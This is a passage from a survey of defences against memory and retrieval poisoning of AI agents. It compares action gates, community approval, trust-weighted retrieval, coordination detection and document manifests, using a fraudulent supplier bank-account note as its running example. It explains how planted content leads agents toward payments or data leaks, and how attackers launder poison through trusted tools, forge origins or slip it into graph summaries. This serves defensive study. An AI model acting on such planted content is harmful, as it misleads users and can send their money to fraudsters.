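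### Three permissions

| Permission | What the agent may do | The supplier note |
|---|---|---|
| Inform an answer | Mention the content, with its source | "A web page gives a new account number, which nobody has confirmed" |
| Count as established | State the content as fact and prefer it to older entries | The new number replaces the old one in memory |
| Authorise a consequential action | Use the content in a step with outside effects | The agent pays the new account |

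Permission to promote content is separate from permission to act on it. A firm might record a supplier's new bank account as genuine and still want a manager to approve large payments to it. An employee might approve one refund to an unfamiliar account without making it the supplier's account on record.

Louck's design gives each memory a class when the software saves it. Untrusted content gets "none", the agent's own notes get "inform", and content from the user or a trusted tool gets "act". The agent has no authority to act on a memory classed as "none", but it can still mention that memory in an answer. Unlike SAGE-Mem, which distinguishes evidence from belief, the design has no separate class for established facts.

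### Louck's check before an action

When the agent proposes a consequential action, such as paying an invoice to the account number from the web page, Louck's software runs a fixed procedure.

1. Find the security-relevant value, such as a payee, a setting or a recipient. Here it is the new account number.
2. Find the untrusted items among the retrieved memories that push this value. Here there is one, the supplier note.
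3. If there are no such items, allow the action. A payment to the old number in the firm's records would pass at this step.
4. Find the independent trusted sources that support the value. The firm's records give the old number, so there are none.
5. If there are at least two such sources, promote the untrusted items and allow the action.
6. If the user has given a fresh approval for this exact action, use up the approval and allow the action.
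7. Otherwise, deny the action.

The fraudulent payment fails at step 7 unless an employee approves it. If the supplier really had changed banks, the firm's updated records and a confirmation from the bank could both support the new number, and the payment would pass at step 5.

The approval in step 6 is a single-use token that covers the tool, the value, the amount, a one-time number and the time. If an employee approves €4,000 to one account, the token can't be used for €40,000, a second payment or a different account, even if something changes the account number between approval and payment. The approval also doesn't promote the note, so if the firm has no second trusted source for the account, the next invoice will need another approval.

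As written, Step 3 allows any value that no untrusted item suggests, so an account number the model invented would pass. Requiring every payee to come from a trusted source or an approval would prevent this. Step 2 can also fail, because the software has to infer which memory the agent used. In one set of tests it did this by comparing text, and Louck concedes that an attacker could evade the comparison by disguising the value.

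### What each part of the design contributes

Louck removed parts of the design one at a time and reran three kinds of attack on eight models. The blatant attacks used openly hostile planted text, while the disguised ones used text that looked harmless. In the third kind, the attacker knew the defence and added false endorsements to the text, such as a claim that the finance department had verified it.

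| Version | Blatant | Disguised | False endorsement | Task utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44% | 28% | 22% | 96% |
| Full design | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Without origin binding | 44% | 28% | 22% | 96% |
| Without promotion through trusted sources | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Without the decision log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Without origin binding, attacks succeed as often as they do with no defense. Without promotion, the design is just as secure but blocks legitimate tasks that depend on outside information, and utility falls from 96% to 77%. The drop depends on how many such tasks the benchmark contains, so it could be larger for a purchasing agent that constantly deals with new suppliers and smaller for one that only reorders from existing suppliers. The decision log lets an investigator see later which actions the software allowed and whether anyone has altered the record, but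 it doesn't block any actions.

### How many sources, and when they are independent

The threshold *k* is the number of independent trusted sources a value needs for promotion. Louck varied both *k* and the number of sources supporting a legitimate action. The table shows which actions the software always allowed without the user's approval and which always needed it, depending on how many sources supported them.

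| Threshold | Allowed automatically | Needed the user's approval |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | Actions with one to four sources | None |
| *k* = 2 | Actions with two to four sources | Actions with one source |
| *k* = 3 | Actions with three or four sources | Actions with one or two sources |
| *k* = 4 | Actions with four sources | Actions with one to three sources |

These results follow from the rule, which allows an action when the number of sources is at least *k*. None of the 18 attacks succeeded at any threshold, even *k* = 1, because the attacker controlled no trusted source. The test therefore shows how many extra approvals a higher threshold requires, but not how much security it adds.

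A second test, on three models, examines security when the attacker takes over trusted sources. Louck counts two sources as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and share no upstream data. The firm's own supplier register and the bank's confirmation service could qualify, but two services from one vendor would not. The table compares a version that only counts sources with one that also checks their domains.

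| Sources under the attacker's control | Threshold | Attack success, counting only | Attack success, checking domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two independent | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two in one domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The 67% is probably the share of runs in which the models attempted the action, since the software would no longer block it.

The domain check works only if someone has recorded the domains correctly. Suppose the firm's accounting system and its procurement portal come from different vendors but copy supplier details from the same spreadsheet. A fraudster who alters the spreadsheet gets two confirmations, which the check will treat as independent unless somebody has listed the spreadsheet as a shared source. Such links can account for most of the risk. If an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each of two unrelated sources,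 the chance of taking over both is 1 in 10,000. If both rely on a spreadsheet that the attacker has a 0.5% chance of altering, the chance is at least 50 times higher.

Louck recommends requiring at least two sources for routine, reversible actions, more for large payments or changes to credentials, and a fresh user approval for the most dangerous actions. This is sensible, but a small firm may have only one reliable record of a supplier's account, in which case even *k* = 2 would send every payment based on outside information to an employee.

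### Approval by a community in PerMIT

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mostly from AWS AI Labs, starts from the user's approval and then lets many users share the work of approving. It initially treats only what the user types or confirms as trusted, and the main model cannot read anything else. The main model receives an opaque reference to each untrusted item, while a second model without tools searches the untrusted store.

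Before using an untrusted item, the agent sends it to a confirmation gate, which shows the user the exact text, its source, the user's task and the tool that would receive it. If the user accepts, the software makes a trusted copy for use with that tool and leaves the original untrusted. The user can also approve an item for reasoning only, which lets the main model read it but not use it in a sensitive action.

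The approval is reusable, unlike Louck's token. It covers an exact value and a tool, but not the amount, purpose or time. An employee who approved an account number for a €50 test payment would also have approved it for a €50,000 invoice next year.

In shared memory, an item becomes "community-confirmed" for a tool once enough different users have approved it. Later users can then use it without confirming it themselves.

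- Ten identities must approve the item, and they must come from at least two groups, such as different organisations. Each identity's approval counts once.
- A single valid rejection freezes promotion and flags the item.
- The next eligible users who decide on the frozen item form a panel of up to 31. Twenty acceptances lift the freeze, and 12 rejections remove the item from the shared store.

An attestation service checks identities so that an attacker can't create voters at will. The analysis assumes that the attacker ever controls at most *f* identities, of which at most *s* can join a panel. It also assumes that honest reviewers catch poison with probability at least *q*₁ at the gate and *q*₂ on the panel. The chance that a poisoned item wins promotion in one attempt is then at most

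(1 − *q*₁)ᴺ⁻ᶠ + Σ C(*k* − *s*, *h*) (1 − *q*₂)ʰ *q*₂ᵏ⁻ˢ⁻ʰ, summed over *h* from *m* − *s* to *k* − *s*.

Here *N* is the number of approvals needed, *k* is the size of the panel, *m* is the number of acceptances that lift a freeze, and *h* is the number of honest panel members who accept the poisoned item. The first term is the chance that every honest reviewer needed for promotion approves it, and the second is the chance that a panel wrongly clears it.

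With *f* = 2, *s* = 1 and a 60% catch rate, the first term is 0.07% and the second is 0.83%, which gives a limit of about 0.9%. More than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the panel, so requiring more than ten approvals would hardly help. Lowering the catch rate to just 50% raises the limit to about 10%. The limit covers a single attempt, and a reworded version of the same poison counts as a new item. For 100 versions, the limits add up to about 90%, although PerMIT restricts how many items each identity can submit in a given period.

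### Honest reviewers who approve poison

An attacker with two identities cannot reach ten approvals alone, so the remaining risk comes from honest reviewers' mistakes. The catch rate has to hold even for the weakest reviewers the attacker can target, and for each reviewer regardless of what earlier ones decided. If reviewers share a blind spot, ten approvals may provide little more evidence than one. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, correlated mistakes raised both the upper limit on poison promotion and the rate at which good items were wrongly removed.

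The supplier note is a hard case for this scheme. Unless reviewers telephone the supplier, their catch rate could be close to zero, and at zero the formula gives no protection. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that showing the text doesn't help with false content, and that "trusted" in PerMIT means authorised and of known origin, not accurate. Their machine-checked proofs cover a single user's gate, while the proofs about sharing are only on paper. Both sets of proofs take the quality of decisions at the gate as given.

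The team simulated five billion promotion attempts, and the promotion rate stayed below the limit. They assumed the reviewers' catch rates, so the result supports the formula but is not evidence of how real reviewers would perform.

In a live test, communities of up to 90 AI agents built shared notes on telecom support, and none of 12 planted injections became community-confirmed. With so few attempts, the true rate of confirmation could be as high as 22%, even if the attempts were independent. The injections were direct attacks rather than plausible false facts. The reviewers in each run also used the same family of models, which makes shared blind spots likely.

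Agents given every shared note, without the community filter, scored higher than agents given only the promoted notes: 0.88 against 0.80 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.00 against 0.97 with GLM-5, and 0.90 against 0.89 with Kimi K2.5. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether these differences were larger than chance would produce, but one would expect lower scores with promoted notes if reviewers leave out useful ones.

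### Limiting how far a source can move a belief

A memory can also let every source count for something and limit how much. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, presents Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. For the supplier's account, it might give the old number 95% and the new one 5%. Each new statement shifts the probabilities according to its reliability,

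*r* = min(trust in the channel, confidence of the wording).

Confident wording can therefore never raise a statement above the trust level of its channel. Wording alone would be a poor guide to reliability because the attacker controls it. When Singh phrased false statements confidently, the software that rates wording gave them an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones.

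If there are only two possible values, each statement multiplies the odds of the value it supports by *r*/(1 − *r*). A statement with a reliability of 0.9 multiplies them by nine, one with 0.5 leaves them unchanged, and one with 0.2 divides them by four. If web pages have a trust level of 0.2, each of 50 pages that repeat the false account number further lowers the probability Nous assigns to it.

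Singh tested this by establishing a fact with four trusted statements and then adding false ones from a channel with a trust level of 0.2. Nous kept the true value in every trial, even against 50 false statements. A memory that kept the newest value failed after one false statement, and one that took a majority vote resisted three but failed at ten. The tests were simulations, and the software received the correct trust level for every channel.

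The protection held for trust levels up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55, which fits the formula. At 0.55, 50 statements multiply the odds by about 23,000, while four trusted statements at 0.9 multiply them by only 6,561 in the other direction. The highest safe trust level should also fall as the number of possible answers rises. With three possible account numbers, the formula treats a statement as evidence for its claim at any trust level above one-third, so a channel at 0.4 could win by repetition.

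The same cap suppresses correct information from low-trust sources. When Singh sent correct updates through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. It was 88% where conflicting statements were rare and 21% where they were common. When a source's trust level is below 0.5, the formula counts each of its statements as evidence that the statement is false. If the supplier announced a real change of bank on its own website, and the firm rated that site at 0.3, each repetition would increase Nous's confidence in the old account.

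A trust cap cannot replace source labels that survive rewriting, because it fails against laundering. In laundering, false statements pass through a trusted tool and take on that tool's trust level, and these attacks succeeded 100% of the time. The rate returned to zero when the statements kept the label of their original source, but Singh leaves it to future work to build the software that would carry those labels.

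### When people approve too much

All of these designs eventually rely on a person's approval, which may become habitual, as it seems to have for the code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate*. Neither Louck nor Jiang and colleagues measured how people behave at their gates.

If the firm pays a supplier every week and has no second source for its account, Louck's single-use approvals require 52 requests a year, while PerMIT requires one. People should be more attentive when they get fewer requests, but one mistaken approval under PerMIT would authorise all 52 payments. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing approvals reduced the number each person had to give by 38%.

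PerMIT also makes accepting a value easier than rejecting it. After an acceptance, the agent can reuse the value with that tool, but after a rejection the gate appears again each time the agent tries to use it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol sets no limit on these repeated requests. An employee who has rejected the same account number five times may accept it the sixth time just to finish the task. The protocol would remove this pressure if it stored rejections for a while or asked for a reason to reopen one.

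A language model can make the decision instead. The Trojan Hippo benchmark tests attacks in which a hostile email plants a memory that later causes the agent to send private data to the attacker. No attack succeeded on the four main models when any of the automated reviewers was in use, but the reviewers wrongly rejected 8% to 32% of harmless requests.

When the reviewer in the same benchmark accepted everything, attacks succeeded in 10% of cases with two models and in none with the other two. The rates were this low partly because the model that searches the untrusted store sometimes refused to pass on the attack, so the gate's decision didn't matter. That model would have no reason to refuse an ordinary-looking account number, so these results are only a rough guide to the risk of accepting everything.

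### False content in answers

Louck's procedure runs only when the agent proposes a consequential action. If an employee asks which account the supplier uses, the agent can still answer with the false number. Louck reports that planted content continued to bias answers under every defence tested. Naming the source helps only if the employee notices it. The procedure also doesn't run when false content leads the agent not to act, so a planted note saying that the firm has already paid an invoice could delay the payment unchecked.

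PerMIT narrows this gap by keeping unapproved content away from the main model. Jiang and colleagues prove that hidden differences in the untrusted store cannot change what the agent does if the record of everything shown at the gate is the same. Once someone approves a false statement for reasoning, though, it can influence any later answer. Nous can keep a false value from becoming the preferred answer if the channel labels are right.

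A biased answer can also lead the user to request a payment. Suppose the employee reads the false account number in the agent's answer and types an instruction to pay it. Louck's design and PerMIT both treat values the user types as trusted, so neither would require another approval. Jiang and colleagues recognise that displayed content can influence what people type, but their log would show what the employee had seen only after the payment was made.

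## Using origin labels when memories are retrieved

A check on payments doesn't stop the agent from repeating a false account number in an answer. To reduce that risk, the software can also use origin labels each time the agent searches its memory. *The Price of Safety* (2026) calls such methods read-time defences, which leave the store unchanged and act on what a search returns.

The software can leave the supplier note, which is labelled untrusted, out of the results, rank it lower, limit how many of the results may be untrusted, or pass the note to the model with a statement of its origin. Zep, which sells agent memory, supports the last option in its guidance, *Memory security best practices*. It advises developers to present retrieved memory as untrusted data, which can be evidence for a decision but never permission to act. The model can still ignore such a statement, as Spencer's agent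 did when it repeated flagged claims as fact.

### Leaving untrusted items out

OpenClaw, a deployed product, uses origin labels to keep some text out of the agent's longer-term memory, according to its documentation. The software labels each stored chunk of text as owner, agent, untrusted or system. It keeps the label outside the text and never sets it to "owner" by default. A background process called dreaming condenses the agent's notes into longer-term memory, and the software removes untrusted and system items before it builds the prompt for that process. After a tool returns anything from the network, the software also labels the agent's later messages in that turn as untrusted. A purchasing agent that looks up delivery dates online would carry none of its later conclusions from that turn into longer-term memory, including the correct ones. The documentation warns that tools with file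 access can still write to memory directly.

*Forget to Improve* (2026) applies a trust threshold in a small on-device memory that ranks entries by how useful they seem. Poisoned entries can seem very useful, and about 80% of injections succeeded without the threshold. With it, none succeeded, whether the store held two poisoned entries or 15. The paper calls this result structural, because every injected entry had an origin that put it below the threshold. Some injections succeeded again when the attacker forged a more trusted origin.

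### How far trust can outweigh similarity

Lowering an item's rank should be gentler than excluding it. Karunanidhi tested this in Aegis, the memory layer whose screen had refused none of 360 false exchanges. Aegis fetches more memories than it needs and reorders them by

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust + three other terms.

Similarity measures how close a memory's meaning is to the question's. Trust is 0 for untrusted memories, 0.5 for unknown ones, 0.7 for internal ones, 0.85 for privileged ones and 1 for system ones. The other terms cover how useful a memory has been, its age and its provenance metadata. If these are equal for two memories, an internal memory outranks an untrusted one only while

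similarity gap < (*w*ₜ × trust difference) / *w*ₛ.

The similarity gap is the untrusted memory's similarity minus the internal memory's, and the trust difference here is 0.7. Aegis shipped with a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, so the trust difference can offset a similarity gap of up to 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. Karunanidhi also tried a trust weight of 0.35 and a similarity weight of 0.45, which raise this margin to 0.544. Because the false exchanges reused the question's wording, their similarity was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence, which is above the first margin but below the second.

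Suppose an employee asks for the supplier's account number. The firm's own record has a similarity of 0.50 to the question, and the false note has 0.82. At the shipped weights, the record scores 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.405 and the note scores 0.60 × 0.82 = 0.492, so the false note ranks first. The other weights reverse the order, with the record scoring 0.470 and the note 0.369.

### Results at the two settings

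The first four rows of the table show the original test, in which only the false exchanges had untrusted labels. Each row covers the same 120 questions.

| Content of the store | Trust weight | Accuracy | False exchange ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | – | 0.850 | – |
| Poison | Off | 0.300 | 100% |
| Poison | 0.15 | 0.317 | 87% |
| Poison | 0.35 | 0.475 | 2% |
| Poison, plus harmless untrusted content | Off | 0.3167 | 100% |
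| Poison, plus harmless untrusted content | 0.35 | 0.7000 | 0% |
| True evidence labelled untrusted, no poison | Off | 0.8583 | – |
| True evidence labelled untrusted, no poison | 0.35 | 0.0417 | – |

At the shipped setting, the agent answered 38 questions correctly instead of 36, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.80). At the higher setting, it answered 57 correctly, a clear improvement (p = 0.0015), but the memory still retained only 56% of its utility.

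Only poison had the untrusted label in these tests, so the label alone could have identified it. Karunanidhi therefore built a store in which about 94% of the untrusted items were harmless exchanges without evidence. The higher trust weight still raised accuracy from 0.3167 to 0.7000. Karunanidhi calls this an upper bound because the weight also removed harmless distractors. However, those had filled only about one in 15 places in the search results, which seems too few to explain why accuracy rose so far above the 0.475 in the original store. The share of poison in the results might explain it, but Karunanidhi doesn't report that figure for this store.

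The last store contained no poison, and the exchanges that held the true answers were labeled untrusted. Accuracy was 0.8583 with the trust weight off, but fell to 0.0417 with the weight at 0.35 because no true evidence reached the model for any of the 120 questions. Abstentions made up 96.2% of its answers. Abstaining is safer than giving a false answer, but it doesn't help an employee who needs to pay an invoice. Karunanidhi had predicted the loss from the formula before running the test.

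### Why true evidence disappeared

In the supplier example, suppose the supplier really has changed banks, and the agent's note of the genuine web notice has a similarity of 0.50. At the higher setting, that note scores 0.225. A trusted memory scores at least 0.245, even if its similarity is zero, so every trusted memory outranks the genuine note. The false note scores 0.369 and ranks below only those trusted memories with a similarity above about 0.28.

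The penalty therefore affects honest untrusted content more than text that an attacker has worded to match the question. This fits the results, since false exchanges still filled 8.8% of the retrieved text in the original store at the higher setting. The higher weight is also not strictly the hard exclusion filter that Karunanidhi describes. One trusted memory with a similarity above about 0.5 takes only the first of the 15 places in the search results, so untrusted memories can still rank below it, although Karunanidhi argues that this is impossible.

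An attacker could exploit this penalty to hide genuine information by making it arrive through an untrusted channel. A firm could do the same by accident if it labels a good source too cautiously. Karunanidhi estimates that a store with 10% of its evidence labelled untrusted would lose about 10% of its answers. The loss could be greater for answers that need several memories. If an answer needs two, and each has an independent 10% chance of being untrusted, the agent would lose 19% of such answers.

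### What the result covers

Karunanidhi concludes that a trust term added to the score has no usable setting, because a weight large enough to stop the attack also excludes honest untrusted content. The tests covered margins of 0.175 and 0.544 but nothing between them. A margin of 0.35 would put the genuine record above the false exchanges, and it might let some untrusted evidence through. The amount would depend on how widely similarities vary in the store, and Karunanidhi used only one embedding model and one memory system. The attacker also did not try to improve the false text, so stopping a better attack might require a larger margin.

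The margin formula applies to any score that adds weighted trust to weighted similarity, but not to scores that multiply by trust, to filters or caps, or to the trust ceiling in Singh's Nous. When Singh removed the trust signal and left the rest of Nous unchanged, the attack succeeded every time, so the protection comes from the label, not the probability calculation. None of these methods helps once laundering has given false content a trusted label.

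### Multiplying by trust in MemPoison

Gao and colleagues tested a method called Source Reliability Retrieval in MemPoison. It multiplies each memory's relevance by a source weight and gives the model the three memories with the highest results. The weight is 1.0 for the initial background records, 0.9 for summaries of past episodes, 0.7 for user input, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents.

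Under this rule, the ranking of two records depends on the ratio of their relevance scores rather than the difference. A background record outranks a tool result unless the tool result is more than 2.5 times as relevant. A relevant tool result can therefore outrank an irrelevant background record, whose near-zero relevance stays near zero when multiplied by 1.0.

The table lists the corruption rate for each attack type. The combined defence adds the consistency check and the novelty filter, both of which run before an entry is saved.

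| Defence | All cases | One record | Several records | Dormant record | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 94.40% |
| Source reliability | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 93.98% |
| Combined | 10.70% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 93.77% |

Reweighting cut corruption by two-thirds when the attack depended on several records, but hardly affected attacks that used one. This is probably because the search returns only three records. An attack split into three fragments needs all three places, so one trusted record can displace part of it, while an attack in a single record needs only one place. With the similarities from the earlier example, the firm's record would score 0.50 and a false note from a browsing tool would score 0.328. The firm's record would rank first, but the model would still receive the false note unless two more trusted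 memories scored above 0.328.

The combined defence has the lowest corruption rate in the benchmark, about half that of the consistency check alone. Gao and colleagues don't report a version without the reweighting, so its contribution is unclear. The clean runs also don't show how much accuracy is lost to reweighting, because their facts come from the background records, which keep their full weight. Karunanidhi, by contrast, used the last store to test what happens when the true answer has a low-trust label.

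### Capping the share of untrusted text

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted memories. This would keep them from crowding out trusted memories without excluding them altogether. Karunanidhi didn't build or test such a limit, and no one appears to have published a test since.

The attack on Aegis suggests that the right cap on untrusted content would be hard to choose. The three false exchanges took three of the 15 places, so a cap of 20% would have changed nothing. A cap of one place would still have let in a false exchange, because one ranked first for every question. A genuine web notice about the supplier's new bank would then lose its place to the false exchange. Reserving a minimum number of places for untrusted content would make this worse, since it would guarantee the attacker a place.

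A tight cap would still leave 14 places for trusted memories, so the model would probably receive both the firm's record and the false number. It would then have to choose between them, which makes labelling each memory with its origin more useful.

*Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) limits each writer's influence instead of each trust level's share. It covers graph memories, which store facts as linked items and can use the links to decide what to retrieve. The software records who wrote the text behind each link and limits how much one writer can change what is retrieved. The paper proves this limit holds for PageRank, which ranks items by the links that lead to them, and tests it on two other methods. The limit applies to each identity separately, so an attacker with many identities could exceed it.

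*Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) describes RobustRAG as having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers, so that a minority of poisoned passages can't dominate. This suits facts that many passages state, but if one record gives the supplier's real account number and three notes give the false one, the false number has more support.

Any limit on search results also misses text that reaches the model by other routes. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes a search in the memory system Memora that returned 12 facts, none of them poisoned. Memora also supplied seven episodes linked to those facts, and one contained the poison. In another system, Letta, an email instruction planted in session 1 entered a block of memory that the model always receives, and it was still first in the list of memories before session 20. A limit would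 have to count linked and permanently loaded text too.

### Looking for coordinated entries

The provenance record can also show that several retrieved memories have a suspicious history in common. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, a paper for a workshop at ICML, calculate three measures for each batch of retrieved entries:

- **Burst:** the share of pairs that someone wrote within a set time of each other.
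- **Writer overlap:** 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries.
- **Context overlap:** the largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as a session name.

In one MemShield example, the agent retrieves four entries on whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. One account wrote three of them within four seconds in a single session, and the fourth is a much older encyclopedia entry. Three of the six pairs of entries are close in time (0.50), the four entries have two writers (0.50), and three of the four share a session (0.75). MemShield combines these values into a score of 0.91, which is above its threshold of 0.78, so it flags the batch without using a language model. If a batch scores below the threshold, a language model judges each entry.

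The team tested 48 combinations of models, search methods and datasets. The language model judge alone caught 38% of poisoned batches on average, and the metadata check alone caught 99%. The two together also caught 99%, so the judge added almost nothing to detection.

The false positive rate is less impressive. The abstract by Deshmukh and Das gives an upper bound of about 8.2%, but the presentation slides report a measured average of 9.6%, with 23 of the 48 combinations above the 10% target. The bound is 0.05 + 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of clean batches the team used to set the judge's threshold, here 30. This bound covers only the judge. The metadata check adds its own false alarms, about 5% by design, because its threshold is the score that 95% of clean batches stay below.

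The abstract also reports 67.8% fewer judge calls than judging every entry, but most of that reduction comes from the mix of test cases. Two-thirds of the test batches were poisoned, and the metadata check flagged nearly all of them before the judge ran. Most clean batches still go to the judge, so an agent whose searches were almost all clean would avoid only about 5% of the calls.

MemShield caught 73% of batches with two poisoned entries, 93% with three and 100% with four or more. Recall fell to 47% when attackers disguised all three signals. A lone poisoned entry is outside its scope, so it would not catch the single supplier note. It might catch the three false exchanges in Karunanidhi's attack if they were stored together, though Deshmukh and colleagues didn't test this.

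Ordinary agent memory could also trigger false alarms. If the purchasing agent spends ten minutes on one supplier and saves four notes, the notes share a writer and session and have almost the same timestamp. The test datasets cover question answering and code search, so they give little indication of how often this would happen.

*GuardRAG* (2026) looks for coordination in the content of retrieved documents instead of their metadata. It removes duplicates, groups documents by meaning and discards suspicious groups, with no extra language model calls. According to the paper, the method is weak when a search returns only a few poisoned documents, and it may discard genuine documents that agree closely. For example, five real invoices with the same account number could look much like five copies of a false invoice.

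## Admitting documents to a retrieval corpus

A person or program has to add each document to a retrieval corpus before a search can return it, so documents can be checked before they appear in search results. Suppose the purchasing agent also searches the firm's collection of contracts, price lists and supplier notices, and a crawler fetches the web page with the false bank details. If the firm keeps the page out of the collection when it arrives, no later search has to filter it out.

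### From file to index

| Step | What the software does | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Downloads the file | Whether its source, signature and hash match an approved list |
| Parse | Extracts the text from a web page or PDF | Whether the text contains anything a human reader of the page would not see |
| Split | Cuts the text into chunks | Whether each chunk keeps the document's identity and origin label |
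| Embed | Turns each chunk into an embedding | How the embedding compares with those already in the corpus |
| Index | Stores the embeddings and, in some systems, a summary or graph written by a language model | Whether that new text also has an origin label |

Splitting documents into chunks can do harm even without an attack. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that chunks that are too small can break up a text's meaning. If a supplier's notice has "draft, not yet in force" in its heading and the account number two paragraphs later, a search may return the number without the warning.

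### Filters that look for unusual documents

Mu and colleagues explain that a poisoned document must both rank high in a search and mislead the model. The main admission filters check for side effects of an attacker's attempts to do both.

| Filter | What it flags | It works only if the poison | Harmless content it may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Text that a language model finds improbable | Reads unnaturally | Part numbers and tables |
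| Embedding distance | Embeddings far from the corpus's normal range | Differs from the corpus in subject or style | The first document on a new subject |
| Centrality | Embeddings close to unusually many others | Targets many questions at once | Overviews and lists of common questions |
| Similarity | Documents that nearly repeat one another | Arrives in several versions | A new edition of a manual |

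A single fluent passage about one question may have none of these features. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) studies an attack that uses such a passage. A language model writes it in at most 100 words, mentioning the correct answer and dismissing it in favour of a false one. The attack's success varied widely across eight models, and each of five defences failed to stop some attacks in some settings. Those defences run when someone asks a question, so the results don't measure admission filters, but they show that an attack can succeed without the odd wording and multiple copies that two of the filters look for.

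Tests of the filters are also discouraging. In Gao and colleagues' MemPoison benchmark, a perplexity filter hardly reduced corruption and cut clean accuracy by a third. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) tested an embedding-distance filter on 174 altered versions of 12 government-style passages, each version with a single figure changed. With either of two embedding models, the filter caught none of them at thresholds of 0.08 or 0.05. At 0.02, it caught one with the first model and three with the second. Changing a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the original and altered embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

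Patil also offers a proof for models that average the vectors of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a passage. If the passage has *n* tokens and the figure takes up *t* of them, then

change in embedding ≤ (*t*/*n*) × *B*,

where *B* is the largest change in any one token's vector. A single figure in a long passage therefore barely moves the average. The proof assumes that only the figure's own tokens change, but in most current embedding models each token's vector also depends on its neighbours. The claim to have proved this for every embedding-based defence is therefore too strong, and the measurements are better evidence.

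Published success rates for such defences also call for some caution. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 118 studies of RAG protection in *Protection Is Not One Event*. At least 94% of the studies on resisting manipulation reported an improvement, and none reported an adaptive attacker getting through. But most of the evaluations they surveyed used attackers who did not adapt, so these results probably reflect the choice of tests as much as the strength of the defences.

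### A manifest of approved documents

A firm can instead admit documents by origin, using a manifest that lists each approved document and its hash. A master's thesis by Yingyan He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tests this on UK building guidance, with its main hypotheses registered before the first attack. The corpus held two official volumes split into 850 chunks, and the 150 questions asked for facts such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

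LightRAG, the open-source system in the test, searches both these chunks and a graph. During indexing, a language model picks out entities, such as a type of stair, and the relations between them, and writes a description of each. The system then merges descriptions drawn from different places. When a user asks a question, the answering model receives both chunks and descriptions.

An attack counted as successful only if the answer left out the correct value, gave the attacker's value and was not a refusal. With five planted passages per question, an attack modelled on PoisonedRAG succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, and an attack aimed at the graph succeeded on 22. Answers left out the correct value more often than they gave the attacker's value, and in the first attack about 60% of answers left out the correct value.

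The manifest filter gave each chunk a trust score and added that score to the search ranking. A chunk from an approved file with the right hash scored 2, and a planted one scored −1, which was low enough to keep it out of the model's context. In one run, about 55 planted chunks per question were among the search candidates, but none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from a planted document.

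The thesis compared the filter with two other defences, using the graph attack on 72 questions. A graph check removed relations whose numbers contradicted a table of official values. An answer check withheld any answer that a small language model could not confirm from the cited evidence.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Refused under attack | Correct under attack | Correct on questions not attacked |
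|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Manifest filter and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The configuration in the last row has the lowest attack success rate but would make a poor assistant, because it refuses about three-quarters of the attacked questions. The manifest filter alone is far more useful. It loses little accuracy on the clean corpus, as expected, because every genuine document was in the manifest and received the same trust score. The result also depended on another part of the ranking, which penalised chunks that only one search method had found. A version that used a different graph search for this comparison lost 32 percentage points of clean accuracy.

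### Poison that arrived through the graph

With the manifest filter on, 5 of 216 attack runs still succeeded, although the answers cited no planted chunk. To find out how, the thesis recorded everything the model received for two such questions, three times each. In all six recordings, the false claim was in the entity or relation descriptions, not in the chunks. The filter had removed the planted chunks, but the language model had already copied their content into the graph during indexing, and the descriptions did not record which documents they came from.

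Two questions are too few to show how often this happens, but a test with a genuine document gave similar evidence. The test added a 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance to the corpus and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 with it in the manifest, and 17 with it indexed but missing from the manifest. In the last case, the filter blocked the amendment's chunks, but accuracy didn't fall because the information came through the descriptions. The amendment's wording was distinctive enough to trace for 16 questions, and it appeared in the descriptions for 14 of them and in the chunks for none.

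In a system without a graph, the same filter would probably have left the score near 3 out of 20. The filter can't distinguish a genuine amendment from a forged one, since neither is in the manifest on the day it arrives. The thesis also reports a separate test without defences, in which three forged amendment notices were planted and all 18 answers presented the false value as current. The scoring still marked many of these answers correct because they also quoted the old value, which they described as superseded.

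Someone therefore has to confirm a new amendment with the issuing body, just as an employee has to phone a supplier to confirm a change of bank. The thesis recommends doing this before indexing, so that an unapproved document never reaches the graph. It did not test this, and all its results come from one system and one answering model.

### Labels on everything derived from a document

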